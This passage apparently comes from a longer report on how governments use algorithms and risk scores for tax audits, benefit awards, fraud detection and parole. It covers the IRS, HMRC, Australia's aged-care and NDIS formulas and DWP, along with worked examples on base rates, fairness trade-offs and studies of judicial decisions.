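The IRS's selection methods have multiplied over the decades. According to an agency document obtained by Tax Notes and cited by Money, the IRS has more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for finding the most valuable cases for audit, debt collection and criminal investigation. To try to bring this work together, the agency hired Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, for a pilot that tested three AI models.

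HigherGov's *2032H518A00029-205AE925F00071* (2025), an entry in a database of government contracts, describes the project as a "case selection pilot" worth up to $1.8 million, running from January to July 2025. *Money* could not establish in May 2026 whether the IRS was going ahead with it, but HigherGov's records suggest that at least some of the work continued. They list a $2.4 million order for "Compliance 2.0 / case selection" that began in July 2025 and a $2.25 million order for "fraud detection & compliance analytics" that began in March 2026.

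The 2026 order pays for the Selection and Analytic Platform, or SNAP, which is older than the pilot. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2023) described SNAP as a tool that staff used to investigate suspected fraud through manual searches, without machine learning. The contract descriptions are too brief to show whether it now scores ordinary returns. SNAP is separate from the Palantir platform that criminal investigators have used since 2018, for which the IRS has paid more than $130 million, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining*.

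A single platform could stop two divisions from pursuing the same person and let managers compare cases that now sit in different systems. But someone would have to define "value" for all those cases, and the pilot of the individual-return model showed that bringing in the most money and minimizing needless audits can require different choices. A mistake in a shared ranking would also affect more cases than a mistake in one of 700 methods.

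Pooling the data also carries risks. The IRS already holds records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers in a central store, the Enterprise Data Platform, which it intends to use for case selection. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies for the Enterprise Data* (2026) found that some users could still access the platform after losing their permission, although the logs showed no improper access to taxpayer records.

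### Britain and Senegal

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), relies on a system called Connect, which links tax returns with information from outside sources to find people whose declared income is inconsistent with other records. The Finance Act 2011 lets HMRC require bulk data from organisations such as banks. If a shop declares £60,000 in sales and its card processor reports £90,000, HMRC can ask about that specific discrepancy. The shopkeeper might explain it by showing that some of the payments belonged to another business. A high DIF score doesn't identify a discrepancy to ask about, but it can draw attention to a return that no outside record contradicts, such as one from a trader paid in cash.

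Poorer countries often have fewer outside records to link to tax returns. Senegal's tax authority has taken part in trials that compare the firms an algorithm selects for audit with those its own inspectors select.

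## How benefit agencies calculate awards and flag claims

Benefit agencies look for false claims in much the same way as tax authorities look for false returns, but they also have to work out how much to pay each claimant. This is fairly simple when a benefit depends on income, but harder when an older or disabled person needs help with washing or cooking, because the agency has to turn that need into a sum of money.

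Some agencies calculate awards with a fixed formula. The formula doesn't predict anything, so no later event shows whether an award was right, as a new conviction might for a parole score or a finished audit might for the choice of whom to audit. An award can be too small or too large for a person's needs, but experts may disagree about which.

### Australia's aged-care formula

Since November 2025, a formula has set the funding that older Australians receive for help at home. An assessor, usually visiting in person, fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care assessment manual* (2026) describes 13 sections, with extra questions that appear only when relevant and built-in tests for problems such as dementia, depression and incontinence. The mobility test records what people can do rather than what they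 usually do, so a man who can get out of his chair only with great effort may look more independent than he is.

One algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department calls this a rule-based process set out in law, not artificial intelligence. Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a guide from a care provider, lists budgets from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Level 4 is worth A$29,696 and level 5 is worth A$39,697, so an error of one level can cost someone about A$10,000 a year.

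Priority also affects how long applicants wait. In June 2026, urgent applicants got funding within a month, while those with standard priority waited seven to eight months, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Some people start on 60% of their budget until the rest becomes available, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). At level 5, 60% is about A$23,800, which is less than the full budget for level 4.

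The assessor also writes a support plan, which a delegate (an official with the legal power to approve services) must sign off. Neither can change the funding level. Guidance issued in May 2025 said assessors could adjust the tool's results. But a Senate inquiry later heard that the government had already decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove this power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

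Staff can change the answers, however. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new option to reopen an assessment after a delegate has reviewed it. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, calls this a workaround. Reopening an assessment is a reasonable way to correct a mistake, such as a fall that the assessor forgot to record. But if every answer is accurate and the funding level still seems wrong, the assessor could change the level only by entering a less accurate answer.

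The older person can ask for a review. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June the department had closed 606 of them. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, which is 59% of the 224 in those two groups. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review have more reason than most to think that their award is wrong, so the 59% cannot be taken as the error rate for everyone.

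### Consistency and clinical judgment

The government defends the formula by arguing that money is limited and that people with the same needs should get the same help, whoever assesses them. Labor senator Anita Green argued that an unrestricted power to override results would undermine fairness and slow access to care. The concern is real, because if some assessors raised their clients' levels more readily than others, those clients would take money from the budget while people with stricter assessors went without. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, also told Parliament that the algorithm depends on what assessors record and does not replace them, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026).

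But a formula that gives too little weight to a symptom will consistently underfund everyone who has it. In June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly. Liao reports that the tool had repeatedly failed to identify how urgent such cases were.

Critics writing in Aged Care Insite point out that the tool combines 11 tests, each with its own error rate, and argue that the errors compound. This argument is only partly convincing. If each test had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 69% of assessments would contain at least one error, but many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level and some would cancel out. The critics' stronger objection is that no study has shown how well these combined assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare.

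The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had published details of the classification algorithm earlier that month, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce an assessment from them. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

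In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports that a Senate hearing was told the algorithm had never been trialled before its introduction. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have tested whether assessors can use the questionnaire without testing whether the final formula gives people suitable budgets.

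The Ombudsman wants delegates to be able to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. An opposition bill to let assessors override the tool passed the Senate in 2026 but stalled in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee called for a similar change in November, and notes that an override would not fix the flaws in the formula itself. The government instead plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

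### I-CAN and disability budgets

Australia plans a similar change for disabled people. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the country's disability support scheme, has licensed an assessment called I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. The agency aimed to start using it to set budgets in mid-2026, but *I-CAN v6 and new framework planning*, a guide by the training company etrainu, gives a new date of 1 April 2027.

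The NDIA says accredited assessors will meet participants aged 16 and over and ask about the support they need. A second questionnaire covers their personal and environmental circumstances. The NDIA's *a new way of planning* says people with more complex needs may also have to supply reports from the professionals who treat them. The assessor then sends a report to a delegate, who must give the participant a copy, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Step 2. The support needs assessment*. The rules set out how the budget is calculated from the report.

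An unconfirmed news report, latestpronewszone's *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025), claims that staff will have to approve each budget but will not be able to alter it, and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* (2026) found that participants have asked for clear ways to dispute decisions and that many do not understand how their I-CAN scores will affect their budgets. A copy of the assessment report would help participants find a wrong answer, but they could not tell how much money it had cost them without a clear explanation of how budgets are calculated.

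The NDIA's *Developing a new support needs assessment* promises more consistent information and less work for participants, who now have to gather evidence for their plans. This is a good argument for change, since a system that rewards more professional reports favours people who can afford them. The case for I-CAN, the planned replacement, is less clear. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, cites an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate as evidence that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool.

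The Centre for Disability Studies, one of the organisations developing the new assessment, says in its *I-CAN v6 Support Needs Assessments FAQs* (2025) that the NDIA's version of I-CAN will differ from the ordinary one. The government calls I-CAN the gold standard, but evidence that the ordinary version describes people's needs well would not be enough to show that the NDIA's version leads to adequate budgets. Formulas for home care have already led to court cases in Arkansas and Idaho.

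### Why a mismatch is not an overpayment

Once an agency has set an award, it may compare the claimant's details with records held elsewhere. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has done this since at least 2010. Currie and Spring pieced together its methods from 51 freedom of information requests in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025). DWP matches claims with other agencies' records, including those on housing, student status and immigration. It also uses bank data to look for undeclared savings and a credit reference agency's data to look for undeclared partners.

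The agency first has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is easy if both sets of records include a national insurance number and nobody has mistyped it. Otherwise the agency may have to rely on names and dates of birth. Suppose 500 claimants are called John Smith and a bank has 500 other customers with that name, which makes 250,000 possible pairs. If their dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days, around 14 pairs will match by chance. Requiring the same address would remove most of these false links, but it would also miss people who had moved.

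The agency then decides what counts as a mismatch. It might flag anyone whose recorded wages exceed the declared amount by more than £50 a month. A lower threshold would catch more underreporting but also flag more people over trivial differences, such as a payment that arrived a day late and fell into the next month.

Even when both records are correct and belong to the same person, there may be no overpayment. A joint bank account might contain a parent's savings, and two adults at one address might be flatmates. Averaging earnings over a year, as Robodebt did, can also flag correct claims. Suppose a woman earns £9,600 in four months, loses her job and claims benefits for the next eight. Her earnings average £800 a month over the year, so a rule that uses the average will flag all eight months in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

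A DWP unit called the Risk Review Team uses data matching to check claims already in payment. In 2022 Kate Osamor, a member of Parliament, described 29 constituents whose benefits had stopped while the team reviewed their claims. Many were single mothers from Bulgaria. She later obtained figures showing that 177,638 claims had been suspended and only 7,221 of them, or 4%, reinstated. The rest were not necessarily fraudulent. Some reviews may have been unfinished, and some people may have found work or failed to answer a letter.

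### How a fraud score ranks claims

Data matching finds only the discrepancies that someone has written a rule for. With a fraud score, an agency can also look for claims that resemble past fraud, even if no single record contradicts them. To build the score, analysts label completed investigations by result and fit a model to details of those claims, such as how long they had run or how often the claimant had changed address. The agency then uses the model to score current claims and investigates the highest-scoring ones first.

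The labels "fraud" and "error" matter because they describe different problems. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) argues that before the pandemic, most supposed welfare fraud in the United States was either honest error or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. During the pandemic, organised criminals used stolen identities and automated software to claim unemployment benefits. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of all unemployment benefits paid in that period.

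Errors on a form are a poor sign of fraud, because honest claimants can make mistakes when a form is complicated and a criminal may fill it in correctly. A model trained on data that labels every overpayment as fraud may therefore get good at finding confused people but still miss thieves. Michigan's MiDAS system, which used automated rules to accuse people of unemployment fraud, also failed to distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes.

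### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Even if a model's training data is labelled perfectly, most of the claims it flags may be honest. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 60% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 1,200 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
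| Total | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

The model flags 6,100 people, and 4,900 of them, or about four in five, are honest. Most flags are wrong because the 5% false positive rate applies to 98,000 honest people, while the 60% detection rate applies to only 2,000 fraudulent claims. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same error rates would give 6,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, so most flagged people would have committed fraud. With fraud at 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.2% for half the flags to be correct.

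The model is still useful to investigators. If they chose claims at random, they would find fraud in one case in 50, compared with about one in five among the flagged claims. Precision should be higher still at the very top of the list. The harm to the 4,900 honest people depends mainly on what the agency does next, as these invented costs show:

| What a flag triggers | Cost to each honest person | Cost to all 4,900 |
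|---|---|---|
| A letter asking for documents | 1 hour | 4,900 hours |
| An interview | 4 hours | 19,600 hours |
| A six-week stop to payments of £100 a week | £600 | £2.94 million |

Stopping payments would also withhold £720,000 from the 1,200 fraudulent claimants, so the agency would hold about £4 of honest people's money for every £1 of fraudulent payments. It might repay the honest claimants later, but by then some would have missed their rent. The case for holding a first payment is stronger when the agency suspects a stolen identity, since it may never recover money sent to a criminal.

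Letters can do serious harm too. If one in ten of the honest people did not reply and the agency closed their claims, 490 would lose their benefits. A caseworker who reads the file before the agency contacts anyone could prevent some of this harm. Currie and Spring found that at least one DWP caseworker reviews each flagged claim, but this protects claimants only if the caseworker has the time and information to disagree with the flag.

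### Learning from past suspicions

The selective labels problem affects fraud scores too. Imagine two districts, North and South, with 10,000 claims each and a fraud rate of 2% in both. Investigators distrust people in North, so they check 1,000 claims there and only 100 in South, choosing at random within each district. They find 20 frauds in North and two in South. If analysts treat every unchecked claim as honest, fraud will appear ten times as common in North. A model fitted to those labels will give claims from North higher scores because investigators checked more of them, even though the fraud rates are equal.

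Analysts could avoid this mistake by using only the claims that investigators had checked, which would give the correct rate of 2% in both districts. But that would not help if the results of the checks were biased. If investigators searched more thoroughly in North, and found every fraud in the files they checked there but only half in South, fraud would seem twice as common in North.

Checking a random sample of claims, as the IRS does with tax returns, could expose these errors if every investigator applied the same standard of proof. As Currie and Spring describe them, DWP's Targeted Case Reviews cannot show how much fraud goes unflagged, because they sample claims that an automated system has already flagged.

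Outsiders have little chance to test for such errors. DWP fully answered only seven of the 51 information requests and partly answered another 24. It often withheld details, saying fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. For four requests, it released documents only after someone complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the right to information. Others who had asked for the same documents without complaining did not get them.

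## What theory says about acting on predictions

Suppose a model gives a benefit claim a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Even if that estimate is accurate, whether to investigate also depends on how bad it would be to trouble an honest claimant and how bad it would be to miss a fraud.

### Where to put the cutoff

Let p be the probability that a person has the target outcome, C1 the cost of a false positive and C2 the cost of a false negative. If the agency acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to

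p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If releasing a prisoner who reoffends is three times as bad as holding one who wouldn't reoffend, the cutoff for release is a 25% chance of reoffending. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a monetary value on either mistake.

In the invented example of 1,000 prisoners, the reoffending rate was 60% in the high band, 45% in the medium band and 18% in the low band. If a false positive has a weight of 1 and a false negative a weight of 3, the board should hold the high and medium bands. It then makes 170 false positives and 120 false negatives, for a weighted total of 170 + 360 = 530. The total would be 690 if it held only the high band and 700 if it held everyone. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the same formula gives a higher cutoff of 50%, and the board should hold only the high band.

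Published estimates of the ratio vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites figures for US reoffending tools in which a false negative counts as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those ratios give cutoffs of about 28% and 6%. At 28% the board would release the low band, and at 6% it would hold all 1,000 prisoners, 700 of whom would not reoffend. Each ratio depends on somebody's view of how much a harmless person's freedom is worth compared with preventing a burglary or an assault.

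The formula can also be used to calculate, from a cutoff, how much worse a missed case must be than a wrong flag. A cutoff of 10% makes sense only if a missed case is nine times as bad, whether or not anyone in the agency has ever said so. An agency could publish that ratio even if it kept the scoring formula secret. In Louisiana, whoever set TIGER's risk bands also set this ratio, and did so without a vote.

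All this assumes that a score of 25% means a 25% chance. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions about release before trial. Its designers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data. If courts there used a cutoff that suited the original data, they would detain far too many people.

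### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

The same cutoff can produce different errors in different groups. In the dispute over COMPAS, critics compared false positive and false negative rates, while defenders compared calibration and precision. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal precision cannot also have equal error rates. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group at any cutoff:

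FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups, both with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
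| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone flagged, at 60% precision | 542 | 433 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same precision it also has more wrong flags, and it has fewer non-reoffenders to share them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score x for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score y for non-reoffenders in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is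 0, so that every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including the judgment of a panel of people.

Neither proof shows which standard an agency should relax. In the example, an agency could cut Group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping precision the same, but the score would miss 57% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. Or it could equalise both error rates and let precision differ, so that a flagged person would have a 69% chance of reoffending in Group A and a 60% chance in Group B. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be the best option in some cases.

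One way to equalize false positive rates is to give each group its own cutoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the cutoff for the lower-risk group to 30% raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. The change wrongly flagged more people in the lower-risk group and did not reduce the number wrongly flagged in the other.

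The conflict between fairness standards can be small in practice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites 2023 research that found several standards can be roughly compatible if small violations are tolerated, especially when the model is accurate. It also shows that the impossibility does not always hold when the outcome is an amount, such as tax owed, although similar conflicts can reappear.

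The proofs also don't establish whether the recorded base rates are right. Chouldechova points out that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, a tool calibrated on arrests will reproduce that difference in policing as if it were a difference in behaviour.

### When catching more offenders means more offending

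Both proofs treat base rates as fixed, but people may behave differently if they expect a check. An agency that judges itself by its hit rate, the share of checks that find wrongdoing, will focus its checks where offending is most common, even if checks elsewhere would prevent more of it.

A hypothetical tax authority can audit 1,000 people a year, chosen from 10,000 traders and 10,000 landlords. Without audits, 30% of traders and 20% of landlords would cheat. Auditing an extra 1% of landlords stops one landlord in 100 from cheating, but auditing an extra 1% of traders stops only one trader in 500.

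| Who gets the audits | Cheats caught | Traders cheating | Landlords cheating | Total cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traders | 280 | 2,800 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| 500 of each | 220 | 2,900 | 1,500 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 landlords | 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Auditing only traders gives the highest hit rate but also the most cheating. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt similarly argued that profiling can increase total crime if the profiled group responds less to enforcement than everyone else does.

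In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (2002), the economist Nicola Persico models two groups whose members choose between crime and legal work, depending on what they could earn legally and how likely the police are to search them. The paper gives exact conditions under which making the police search both groups at the same rate reduces total crime. These conditions depend on how legal earning opportunities are spread within each group, because that determines how many people would switch between crime and legal work if the search rate changed.

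If traders were the more responsive group, auditing them would both catch more evasion and deter more of it. The argument therefore shows that a hit rate alone is not enough to judge a selection method, not that agencies should ignore risk. Measuring how each group responds is much harder than counting hits. A tax authority would have to vary the audit rate and then check how honestly people filed the following year, including people it had not audited. The argument is weaker for parole, because holding a prisoner prevents some crimes directly, whether or not it deters anyone else.

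If enforcement can change base rates, it can also avoid the fairness conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) proposes a two-step scheme. The agency first adds randomness to its classifications so that both groups face the same error rates. It then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend equally often, which also makes precision equal. The drawback is that two people with the same classification may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, and find many situations in which the penalties can stay equal. Where the penalties must differ, the scheme would be very hard to defend if the groups were races and the penalty was prison time.

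### Risk is not the same as benefit

Acting on a true positive often fails to prevent the harm, and some interventions make things worse, but the cutoff formula assumes that acting prevents it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants awaiting trial into four types, according to whether police would arrest them again if a judge released them without payment, and whether police would do so if the judge set cash bail instead. The last two columns of the table give invented figures for two sets of 100 defendants.

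| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest if bail is set? | First 100 | Second 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 50 | 40 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 35 | 10 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 5 | 30 |

An ordinary risk score estimates the chance of a new arrest after release. It therefore doesn't separate "preventable" cases from "hopeless" ones, or "safe" cases from "backlash" ones. Both sets of defendants have a risk of 40%, so they would get the same score. But bail cuts the new arrest rate from 40% to 15% in the first set and raises it from 40% to 50% in the second. Bail might increase arrests if, for instance, a defendant who couldn't pay lost a job while in jail.

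A triage score would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each type. The agency would then assign a value to each decision for each type. For example, it could count bail as worse for a safe defendant than for a preventable one. Neither commits a new offence, but bail takes money or liberty from the safe defendant without preventing an offence.

Nobody can see what the same defendant would have done under both decisions, so no record shows which bad outcomes a different decision would have prevented and which would have happened either way. Imai and colleagues can still estimate the average value of a decision rule, but they have to restrict how the values assigned to outcomes combine and assume that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. They have not built a triage score for any real setting. In their analysis of a trial in Utah, whether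 judges did better with a risk score depended on the values the researchers chose.

The same distinction matters in tax. When the IRS piloted its model for individual returns, it found that the returns most likely to contain an error were not always the ones that brought in the most money. The equivalent question for parole is how much another year in prison, or a place on a drug programme, would change what a prisoner does after release. Louisiana first intended to use TIGER only to assign treatment, but even for that purpose, a score that predicts reoffending doesn't measure whether a prisoner would respond to counselling.

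### Better predictions or more staff

An agency can spend money on improving its model or on hiring people to handle more cases. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two for programmes that look for people who need help. They measure success by the share of those people the agency reaches, and divide the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the result is 2, the agency should be willing to pay up to twice as much for the extra capacity as for the better prediction.

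In one mathematical model, better prediction is worth most when the existing predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. When it explains between 15% and 85%, and the agency can't yet reach as many people as need help, reaching one more percentage point of the population is worth at least as much as explaining one more percentage point of the variation. The two can cost very different amounts, so a cheap improvement to the predictor may still be the better use of money.

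They then tested the idea on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. An employment office that saw the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed. It would reach 56% by seeing 25% of jobseekers, and three-quarters by seeing about 40%. A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper, reduced the share reached by only 1% to 8%. An office could make up that loss by seeing a few more people, and caseworkers could understand the tree.

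These results assume that a false positive does no harm, which is reasonable when it leads to an unneeded appointment with a job adviser. They would also apply to finding people who have not claimed a benefit they are owed, or to offering prisoners treatment. They apply only partly to tax audits, where extra staff would find more unpaid tax but also put more honest people through an audit. They don't justify holding more prisoners, because false positives are the main harm in that case.

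Capacity also affects how a ranking treats different groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare a strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a system that reserves a share for each category. They use shelter figures from a large North American city and assume that families rank above single adults for permanent housing. Refugee claimants make up a larger share of families than of single adults. If there is housing for only 5% of people in shelters, about 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others would get it under the strict ranking. That gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants' chances 26% better, even though refugee status plays no part in the ranking. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%.

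Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the small absolute gap, while people waiting for housing notice the relative one. But relative gaps can look alarming when everyone's chances are tiny, and the places reserved for single adults leave fewer for families, who may need housing more. Their argument about budgets is stronger. Under a strict ranking, a budget cut falls first on the lowest category still receiving anything, and a more accurate ranking would not change that. An agency therefore can't assume that a good model will let it spend less without affecting who gets served.

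### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that governments should presume many of these systems illegitimate. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. This excludes fixed rules such as Robodebt's. A strict reading also excludes most tax and fraud scores, because a return or claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. Parole tools built with machine learning fit the definition best, though Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply to other systems in proportion to how closely they resemble it.

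They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and a tool that predicts child maltreatment. They then checked each for seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target outcome may be a poor stand-in for what the agency cares about, as arrests are for crimes.
- The people scored may differ from those in the training data.
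- Individual lives are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- People can't effectively challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence for every flaw in every system. This result is less conclusive than it sounds because they picked the eight systems for their importance, not at random, and some of the evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar systems. For a life insurance tool, none of the seven findings rests on concrete evidence about the tool itself. They attribute such gaps partly to developers' secrecy, which is a fair complaint, but the evidence is still missing.

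Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues also argue that fixing the flaws would remove much of the appeal. Proper appeals need staff who can explain and correct decisions, and paying them uses up the savings from automation. Finding out whether an intervention works may take an experiment and years of waiting. They conclude that developers and agencies should have to show that a system is justified before using it, so that campaigners don't have to prove harm afterwards.

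If an agency drops the score, someone will still have to decide, and human judgment has many of the same faults. A parole board can't see unreported crimes either. It rarely learns what would have happened to the people it refused, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to its judgments. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and concludes that agencies should fix the tools rather than abandon them.

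Wang and colleagues partly answer this by noting that officials' judgment isn't the only alternative. An agency could use simple published categories, or draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, although they accept that a lottery may be wrong for decisions such as bail. They also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. This limits their presumption, because an agency could rebut it by showing that its score does better than the officials, rules or lottery it would otherwise use.

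It is reasonable to ask the agency for that evidence, since it holds the records and chose to use the score. But the same test should apply to the officials, whose error rates may never have been measured. Evidence that a formula predicts better than a parole board on average would support giving the board the score. It would not be enough to justify a bar like Louisiana's, because a board that has the score can also consider facts the formula leaves out.

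## Whether scores would have decided past cases better

The easiest way to test a score is on cases that officials have already decided. A researcher trains a model on some of these cases, uses it to rank others by risk, and asks what would have happened if officials had followed the ranking. For example, officials might have released the same number of prisoners but started with those the model ranked lowest risk. The score would have done better if fewer of these prisoners would have reoffended than of those the officials actually released.

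Selective labels make this hard to judge, because the ranking will pick some people whom officials kept in prison, and nobody observed what they would have done if released. If the researcher assumes that the model's predictions hold for them too, the results may understate their risk, because a parole board may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a threat he made at the hearing.

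### Lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way around this problem for bail decisions. Cases in New York City are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore test a model on people whom lenient judges released but strict ones would have jailed. They concluded that using a model could have reduced crime without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed without increasing crime.

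Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 100 similar cases. The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 9 miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss it. If a judge released all 100, between 18 and 28 would miss court. Since 9 of those are among the 60 people the strict judge released, between 9 and 19 of the 40 he jailed would have missed court, or 23% to 48%. Without the lenient judge for comparison, the range would be zero to 100%.

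Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used limits of this kind to test whether a judge's decisions could make sense. Judges may disagree about how bad a missed court date is, and they may know things that the records omit. But no consistent way of weighing missed court dates against unnecessary detention can explain why a judge would release one group of defendants, half of whom miss court, and jail another group of the same race and age, of whom at most 30% would have missed it.

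At least five of the 25 busiest judges (20%) failed this test by distinguishing too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The finding depends on an assumption about which facts affect a judge's priorities and which affect only the estimate of risk. A judge who was especially reluctant to jail single parents, and knew that they often missed court, could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. The data also end in 2013, six years before New York changed its bail rules.

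### Parole in New York

Comparing lenient and strict officials works less well for parole. If the most lenient board member grants 40% of requests, the comparison provides no evidence about the other 60%. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, also didn't know which commissioners had heard which cases, so they needed other checks.

The researchers used data on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015. Their model used 91 variables, including age, sentence and arrest history, to predict whether police would arrest a man within three years, for any offence or for a violent felony. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for violent felonies. They then tested the predictions on men whom the board had refused, or probably would have refused in earlier years.

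| Group | Men | Outcome | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused once, then heard again | 3,642 | Release on parole | 20% | 24% |
| Refused, then freed when their sentence ended | 6,784 | Violent felony arrest within three years | 9% | 11.7% |
| Paroled in 2017, when the board was more lenient | 1,998 | Any arrest within one year | 15% | 17.6% |

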